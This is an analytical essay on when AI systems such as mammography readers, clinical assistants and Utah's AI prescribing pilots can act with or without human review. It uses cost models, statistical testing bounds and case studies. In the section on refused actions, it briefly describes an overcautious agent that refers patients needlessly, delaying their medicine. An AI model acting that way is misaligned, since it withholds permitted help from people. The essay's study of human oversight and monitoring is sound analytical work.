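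The trial mainly aimed to show that interval cancers would not rise by 20% or more. It succeeded, because the confidence interval ran from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. But the observed 12% fall could easily be chance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes the result as fewer missed cancers, which is true of the women in the trial but not firmly established for screening in general.

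Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths or unnecessary treatment, so it cannot show how many belong to each group.

The MASAI trial is the best evidence that AI and people can divide medical work well, because it was large, randomised and part of a normal screening programme. But it had no group in which AI read the scans alone, so it does not show how much the remaining radiologists added. It also introduced the risk scores and the marks on the scans together, so their separate effects are unknown.

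### Other ways to divide the cases

Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to comparing radiologists with AI alone. Two radiologists and an AI system each assessed the same scans, so the researchers could work out what different combinations would have found. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0% to 9% more). AI alone found 2% fewer (7% fewer to 4% more). Both results met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists.

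"AI alone" still involved people, because radiologists met to decide whether to recall each woman whose scan the AI had flagged. The AI could therefore replace the first look at every scan, but the trial did not test whether it could replace the final decision.

In a Spanish trial led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot, AI classed 19,917 of 31,301 examinations as normal without a radiologist reading them, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. Two radiologists read the other 11,384 with help from the AI. This strategy cut their reading by 64% and found more cancers than standard reading, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The trial also used standard reading on the same women, which could reveal cancers in examinations the AI had cleared. A clinic that adopted the AI strategy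 would lose that check and would have to read a random sample of cleared scans to replace it.

AI can also act as a safety net after a person has decided. In Germany's PRAIM study of about 463,000 women, the software warned radiologists when they judged a scan normal that it had rated highly suspicious. These warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists also found 20 cancers by investigating scans that the software had already labelled normal. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide.

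| Arrangement | Strongest evidence here | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| AI first, then the person | Everett and colleagues: randomised, written cases | 85%, against 75% without AI |
| Person first, then AI | The same trial | 82%, against 75% before seeing the AI |
| AI warns the person during the work | Penda Health: randomised clinicians, real visits | 16% fewer diagnostic errors |
| AI decides how many people look | Gommers and colleagues: randomised, real screening | More cancers found, 44% less reading |
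| AI replaces one of two readers | ScreenTrustCAD: paired comparison, real screening | Cancer detection no worse |
| AI clears the easy cases | Spanish trial: paired comparison, real screening | 64% less reading |

The evidence does not clearly support having people make a judgement before they see the AI's advice, though this seems a sensible guard against automation bias because they cannot copy advice they have not seen. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in overall scores between the two orders, and physicians who saw the AI's analysis first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* analysed 52 clinical studies and also found larger gains when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output together than when they made a judgement first, according to its abstract, which the health information forum HIFA reposted.

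If the AI is usually better than the person, relying on it improves the average result but makes its mistakes harder to catch. Having the person decide first may still be worth a small loss of accuracy if it helps people keep their skills or if the AI's rare mistakes do serious harm.

A person's judgment can also influence the AI's. When physicians went first, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of their diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should have the AI write its analysis before giving it the physician's.

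### What accuracy scores leave out

Most of these studies give the person and the AI the same case and compare their answers with one correct answer. In a clinic, however, a reviewer may know something the AI does not. The physician at the imaginary Clinic B could refuse the wrong thyroid dose because the nurse had the blood test open. Even a physician skilled at reading the AI's summary would still have needed that test.

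There is some evidence that reviewers make better decisions when they have information besides the machine's output. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had caused the software to show some wrong risk scores. The staff did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the wrong scores, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. They could compare the scores with the caller's account and other records. A reviewer who sees only the AI's summary has much less chance of noticing an error.

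Accuracy scores also tend to leave out what the patient wants. A blood thinner can lower the risk of a stroke while raising the risk of serious bleeding, and two patients with identical records may reasonably choose differently. If a physician departs from the recommended treatment after asking the patient, an experiment could score the decision as an error even though it was right. This is a reason to ask patients what they want, but software can ask them too, and it supports physician review only if the physician has time for the conversation.

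People may also notice when the patients have changed. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes how the University of Michigan's hospital turned off a sepsis alert in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed its patients so much that the software was giving spurious warnings. Clinicians can easily see a sudden flood of alerts, but a gradual decline in the software's performance is much harder to notice because each clinician sees only a few cases and rarely learns how all of them turned out.

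Hundreds of US hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model before an independent evaluation measured its failures. Thousands of clinicians had presumably dismissed its false alarms one at a time. The hospitals could have discovered the problem sooner from these dismissals if they had recorded each disagreement between clinician and model, checked which was right, and compared the results from month to month.

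## Which properties of a task justify full delegation

If hospitals recorded every disagreement between clinicians and software, and which of them was right, they would learn how often the software makes mistakes and what share of those mistakes clinicians catch. Anyone deciding whether to drop human review needs both numbers, and also needs to know how much harm a mistake does and the cost of the reviewer's time.

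### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose an AI agent makes a mistake with probability p, and each mistake causes a loss L. A reviewer catches a share d of the mistakes, and each review costs c. The average cost of an action is then:

acting alone = pL

acting under review = p(1 − d)L + c

Review pays when pdL is greater than c, which means that it prevents more loss than it costs.

Suppose an agent makes one mistake in 1,000 actions, and a reviewer catches 13.6% of the mistakes, as the testers did in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands. At $60 an hour, ten seconds of the reviewer's time costs about $0.17.

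| Loss from one mistake | Loss that review prevents, per action | Cost of review, per action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $0.14 | $0.17 | Review costs $0.03 more than it saves |
| $10,000 | $1.36 | $0.17 | Review saves $1.19 |

The break-even loss is about $1,225. A wrong refund of $50 is far below that, and a deleted customer database is far above it.

A review can save more than it costs and still leave most of the risk. If a mistake costs $10,000, this reviewer lowers the average cost of an action only from $10 to $8.81. An automated check that caught 89% of mistakes for the same price would lower it to $1.27. Having the person also review what the check let through would save money only if a mistake cost more than about $29,000, because the testers caught so few of the commands the check had missed.

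### Good actions refused

The simple model leaves out the harm that reviewers do by refusing good actions. If a reviewer refuses a share r of them, and each refusal costs m, review pays only when:

pdL > c + (1 − p)rm

Suppose the reviewer refuses 3% of good actions, and each refusal causes a delay that costs $50. That adds about $1.50 to the average cost of an action, so review no longer saves money when a mistake costs $10,000. A mistake would now have to cost about $12,200 for review to break even. Refusals matter this much because the agent takes 999 good actions for every bad one.

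An agent that stops when it should have continued causes the same kind of loss. For example, when Doctronic is overcautious and refers a patient to a physician, the patient may run out of tablets while waiting, and a count of wrong prescriptions would not include that harm.

### Errors that many copies share

Copies of one AI system can all make the same mistake on the same morning, whereas a thousand physicians will make mistakes on different days and for different reasons. If a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and their mistakes are independent, it might have about ten mistakes on a typical day. If the mistakes all come from faulty updates, it might have none for 999 days and 10,000 on the next. The average is ten a day in both cases, so the model gives the same pL. But at $1,000 a mistake, the company in the second case loses $10 million in one day, which it may not survive.

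Shared errors are also easier to stop, because the reviewer gets many chances to notice them. Even a reviewer with a 13.6% chance of catching each wrong action would refuse one after seeing about seven, on average. If the reviewer read only one action in 100, and the company halted every copy after the first refusal, the fault would affect about 735 actions instead of 10,000. Reading the sample would cost $17 a day. The same sample would be nearly useless against scattered mistakes, because it would include one only about every ten days and the reviewer would probably miss it.

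This is a good reason to audit a sample of actions even when approving every one isn't worth the money. But the audit has to happen quickly, and the reviewer needs a realistic chance of recognising the fault. More reviews won't help if the agent's summary hides the problem.

### Cost, reversibility and ease of checking

Email providers let software decide which messages are spam, and hardly anyone wants a person to approve each decision. Most mistakes do little harm. By contrast, the drugs Doctronic can renew include blood thinners. Alan Smith, who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, said in an Associated Press story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that these can become dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer. Because the worst mistake can kill someone even if the average harm is low, it makes sense to decide how much to delegate drug by drug.

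A mistake does less harm if it can be undone, provided that someone notices it in time. A spam filter usually moves a message to a folder where the user can find it for several weeks. That is soon enough for a newsletter but may be too late for a job offer that expires tomorrow. Harm from isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, is much harder to undo. Utah lets an AI system prescribe acne creams but prohibits it from ordering isotretinoin. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state is less willing to test a system when the possible harm is greater and harder to undo.

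Designers can sometimes make an agent's actions reversible by having it write a draft first, but this isn't always necessary. Safin and Balta decided against drafts for the public office that used an agent to sort its mail, because a department that received the wrong email could correct the error. They would have added drafts if the agent had been writing to an official case record.

Ease of checking supports both review and delegation. It makes a reviewer faster and more accurate, but it may also let software do the checking. For example, a proof checker can verify every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, so nobody has to read the proof to know that it is valid. (Someone should still check that it proves the right statement.)

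A useless review is a poor argument for full delegation when the system's error rate, p, is unknown. If a company uses AI to translate its safety instructions into a language that none of its staff can read, a manager who approves the translation has a catch rate of about zero. The model correctly implies that this approval is a waste of time. But the company doesn't know p either, because nobody there can count the mistakes. It needs someone who reads the language to review at least a sample.

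### When there is no time to ask

A fighter pilot can lose consciousness in a hard turn, because the force drains blood from the brain, and an unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning. In 2014 the US Air Force began putting an automatic ground-collision avoidance system into service on its F-16s. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft has almost run out of room to recover, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up.

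In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn, and the F-16 went into a dive at more than 600 knots. The instructor, in another aircraft, shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled it out of the dive. By the early 2020s the Air Force credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. Nobody ran a controlled trial, but it is hard to see what else would have saved an unconscious pilot. The count of rescues leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent.

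The designers' priorities were, in order, to do no harm, to stay out of the pilot's way, and to avoid the ground. This order makes sense because an unnecessary pull-up near the ground could be dangerous, and pilots who found the system annoying would switch it off. The system therefore waits until an alert pilot would already have acted, and the pilot can override it. In the model's terms, the designers kept wrongly triggered actions very rare.

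The MCAS software on Boeing's 737 MAX could automatically push the nose down without the pilots' approval, and it relied on a single sensor for the angle of the airflow. In 2018 and 2019, false readings from that sensor repeatedly triggered the software on two flights, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. Boeing had expected pilots to recognise and correct such a fault within seconds.

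When there is too little time for a person to help, the automatic action still has to be better than inaction. The F-16 system acts only when doing nothing would almost certainly destroy the aircraft, so even an imperfect pull-up is an improvement, whereas MCAS acted when doing nothing would have been safe. Most prescriptions can wait a few hours, so lack of time doesn't justify removing the physician from those decisions.

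### Stability, volume and the human baseline

A system's past results are a useful guide only if future cases resemble past ones. Terrain changes little, so a fighter aircraft can still use a map made last year, although it may not show a new radio mast. A hospital's mix of patients can change within weeks, as it did when the pandemic made a sepsis alert unreliable. Delegation can still be justified in an unstable domain such as spam filtering, where spammers keep changing their methods but mistakes do little harm and millions of users report them.

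High volume makes human review time-consuming. Renewals account for roughly 80% of medication activity, according to TechBuzz News (2026), so even a few minutes of physician time for each adds up. But high volume also multiplies rare mistakes. Doctronic said before the launch that its system matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. At that rate, a million requests would produce 8,000 disagreements. Many might be harmless, but John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, warned in Fortune (2026) that even a small error rate can cause real harm at scale.

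High volume helps with measurement. If someone finds out how the cases ended, a system that handles 10,000 cases a day provides enough evidence within a week to detect problems that a small clinic would not see in years.

The system's error rate also needs to be compared with that of the people who do the task now. Researchers compare the crash rate of Waymo's robotaxis with that of human drivers in the same areas, but prescription renewals mostly lack such a comparison. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) argues that clinicians often approve ordinary renewals from a queue, with limited review of recent blood tests or changes in the patient's health, but it acknowledges that national data on this are limited. If the memorandum is right, comparing the AI with a physician who studies each case sets too high a standard. But the state can't know whether the AI is an improvement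 without measuring how often clinicians approve bad renewals from the queue.

### Choices that depend on values

An investor who wants 60% of their savings in shares and 40% in bonds can let software restore that balance every month, because they have already decided how much risk to take. By contrast, a dying patient considering another round of chemotherapy may want more time or fewer days in hospital, and may change their mind after a bad week. An AI system could estimate the odds of each outcome better than any doctor and still be wrong about which one the patient would prefer.

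This property is separate from accuracy, so more testing won't show whether a task has it. Sometimes the system can prompt the user for input. In another example from Safin and Balta, a tool matches projects with public funding, and the applicant checks the tool's description of the project before the search begins. If the tool cannot determine whether a project is eligible for a programme, it flags this and leaves the judgement to the applicant.

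People affected by a public decision may care how an official reached it as well as what it was. Research that Safin and Balta cite found that people considered fully delegated AI decisions less fair than decisions in which a person stayed involved. This is evidence about perceived fairness, not the quality of the decisions, but a government that needs public trust has reason to consider it.

### How much testing is enough

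The loss model needs a value for p, which nobody knows when a system is new. If the system's true failure rate is q, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. A high q would make a long run of successes very unlikely, so n successes in a row put an upper bound on q. Setting the chance to 5% and solving for q gives a bound of about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

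| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

These figures are upper bounds on the failure rate. A system with 500 successes may fail far less often than 0.6% of the time, but 500 trials are too few to show that.

Combining the bound with the loss model gives a rough answer to how many trials are enough. If wrongly refused actions are ignored, dropping the reviewer is justified when pdL is less than c. Replacing p with its upper bound gives:

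n > 3dL ÷ c

With the earlier figures, a company would need about 2,450 trials without a failure before it stopped reviewing actions that could each lose $1,000, and about 24,500 if each could lose $10,000. The number rises in proportion to the possible loss, which fits the Utah Office of AI Policy's statement that it requires more evidence as the risk increases. The number also rises with the reviewer's catch rate, because removing a better reviewer gives up more protection.

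Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US had about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car was at least that safe, a company would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars travelling day and night at 25 mph about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that road testing alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

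Companies can gather evidence faster by counting injuries and crashes, which happen far more often than deaths and so take fewer miles to measure. Waymo has been able to compare its injuries and crashes with those of human drivers. But fewer minor crashes may not mean proportionally fewer deaths.

Software updates weaken the 3/n bound further. Read strictly, the bound applies only to the version that went through the trials, so every update would restart the count. That is probably too strict for a change to a button's colour and about right for a new AI model. For updates between these extremes, a developer can rerun old cases on the new version, but this only shows that it still handles problems the developer already knew about.

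Unusual cases cause a similar problem. If one patient in 1,000 has a condition that the system always gets wrong, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 500 patients will have it. The 0.6% bound would still be correct as an average over a similar mix of patients, but a clinic that later attracted more people with the condition could have a much higher failure rate. Developers often learn more by deliberately looking for such cases than by testing another 500 ordinary ones.

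The bound also assumes that someone notices every failure. If reviewers recognise only half of them, 500 apparent successes give an upper bound of 1.2% on the failure rate. If they recognise only 13.6%, the bound rises to 4.4%.

### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026 Utah began a more ambitious test than its earlier prescription renewals, allowing an AI system from Nolla Health to diagnose acne and start treatment. Lund (2026) reports in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* that patients answer questions, scan their faces from five angles, and may get a prescription within about 15 minutes, with prices starting at $4.99 a month. The system can choose only from approved treatments and must refuse or refer patients who are under 18, are pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne.

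Becker's Hospital Review reported in October 2026 that a physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review prescriptions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then check a weekly sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) also describes weekly samples. The Utah Office of AI Policy, however, says that two physicians must independently approve each prescription in the first stage and that the final stage requires a monthly sample of at least 10%. Lund's report of the company's announcement agrees with the state on both points.

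Weekly samples can reveal shared errors sooner than monthly ones. Suppose the system treats 1,000 patients a month and makes the same mistake with five of them. A 10% monthly sample has about a 59% chance of missing all five. After six months, the chance of missing every case is only about 4%, but by then about 30 patients have had the wrong treatment. Weekly samples of the same total size would be no more likely to include the mistake, but physicians could find it up to a few weeks sooner.

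Before the system can move to the next stage, physicians must agree with its recommendations at least 95% of the time, there must be no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. Nolla Health says clinicians already agree with more than 96% of the recommendations. If physicians agreed in exactly 95 of the first 100 cases, that would be compatible with a true disagreement rate from about 2% to 11%. A disagreement isn't necessarily a mistake, since two dermatologists may choose different creams for the same patient, and the physicians and the AI can both be wrong when they agree, particularly if the physicians see only the same photographs and answers as the AI.

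If none of the first 500 patients has a serious adverse event, the upper bound on the rate is still about 0.6%, or one patient in 170. A rate that high would be unacceptable for an acne cream. Doctors' decades of experience prescribing these creams give reason to expect a much lower rate. The pilot adds little to that evidence, but it can test whether the AI chooses the creams for the right people.

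Even that test may end too soon. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight, but acne creams often take about 12 weeks to work. The system could therefore reach the second stage before anyone knows whether its first prescriptions helped. A skin cancer that the AI mistook for a persistent spot might take even longer to discover.

Despite these gaps, acne is a sensible place to try staged delegation. Most wrong prescriptions would cause irritation or do nothing, and the patient can stop using the cream. Doctors have plenty of time to correct a mistake, and the list of permitted drugs is short. Human review is also expensive compared with the treatment. If a physician's time costs $150 an hour, a two-minute review costs $5, about what the patient pays per month.

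Utah also requires the company to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the system then returns to full physician review. Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months and prohibits the company from disclaiming liability for harm caused by the AI's output. Restoring physician review is the right response when the same error may affect many patients, but it depends on someone recognising the first error.

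### The renewal pilot compared

Doctronic's renewal software does a simpler job, because another clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. But its list covers far more serious conditions.

| | Acne treatment (Nolla Health) | Renewals (Doctronic) |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI decides | Whether to start a cream, and which one | Whether to continue an existing drug |
| Physicians approve in advance | First 100 patients | First 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines |
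| Physicians review everything afterwards | Up to the 500th patient | The next 1,000 |
| Physicians then review | At least 10% each month | 5 to 10% each month |
| Upper bound after the full reviews, if nothing fails | 0.6% | 0.24% |
| Serious harm from a mistake | Unlikely, unless the AI misses another disease | Possible for some drugs, such as blood thinners |

The conflicting accounts of Doctronic's first stage describe different versions of the agreement. Originally, the software could advance after 250 prescriptions in total. The state later changed this to 250 in each group of medicines, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy. This was a clear improvement, because 250 successful renewals of asthma drugs would be very little evidence of how well the software handles heart drugs. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

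About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic's own analyses rated the disagreements between its AI and physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. But Nonalgorithmic reports that later, by the end of September, both reviewing physicians had disagreed with the AI over 13 renewals that raised safety concerns. That is about 0.6% of all 2,317 requests, but the rate among renewals the AI recommended must be higher. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's results for the state.

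Physicians approved renewals in advance for at least the first seven months, so those 13 cases partly show that the first stage worked. They also show why the bound can't be calculated by assuming zero failures. In a letter to the licensing board's chair, the American College of Physicians argued that agreement rates alone don't show that the tool is safe to use independently. That is right, because with a 97% agreement rate, the other 3% could be harmless disputes about timing or dangerous drug interactions.

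Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects to the staged design because human review becomes occasional instead of continuous. Occasional review seems acceptable for acne creams if the early results are good. The objection is much stronger for blood thinners, because one missed change in a patient's health could be fatal and a monthly sample would probably not include that patient. Since Utah now advances each group of medicines separately, it could let the software renew low-risk drugs and have physicians keep approving the dangerous ones indefinitely.

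### From task to arrangement

The table below matches combinations of these properties with five arrangements. It leaves out having a person approve every action, which is most useful as a temporary stage for collecting evidence, or for rare, high-stakes actions that a reviewer can check properly. One job may need several rows. For example, an agent might plan a database migration with a person and then carry it out alone on a test copy.

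| Arrangement | Properties of the task | Example | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | The choice depends on someone's values, or the person knows things the system does not, and there is time to decide | Whether to have more chemotherapy | Mostly judgement, with some evidence that people correct wrong advice when they have other information |
| Approve the plan | Mistakes are costly, there are too many steps to check, and a short plan settles most of what could go wrong | Moving customer records to a new database | Judgement; users reject plans more often than single commands, but nobody has measured how many bad plans they catch |
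| Act with undo | Mistakes show up quickly, and someone can reverse them cheaply before they spread | Fixing a bug on a test copy of a website | Judgement |
| Act with sampled audit | Volume is high, each mistake does little harm, the domain is stable, and errors are likely to repeat | Prescribing acne creams after a successful trial | Judgement, supported by the arithmetic above; the Utah pilots had not tested this stage by the end of September 2026 |
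| Act alone | The system makes fewer serious errors than people within a fixed domain and can stop safely, or there is no time for a person and the action is better than doing nothing | Driving a robotaxi on familiar city streets; pulling up a diving F-16 | Evidence, for these examples: crash rates compared with human drivers, and pilots saved |
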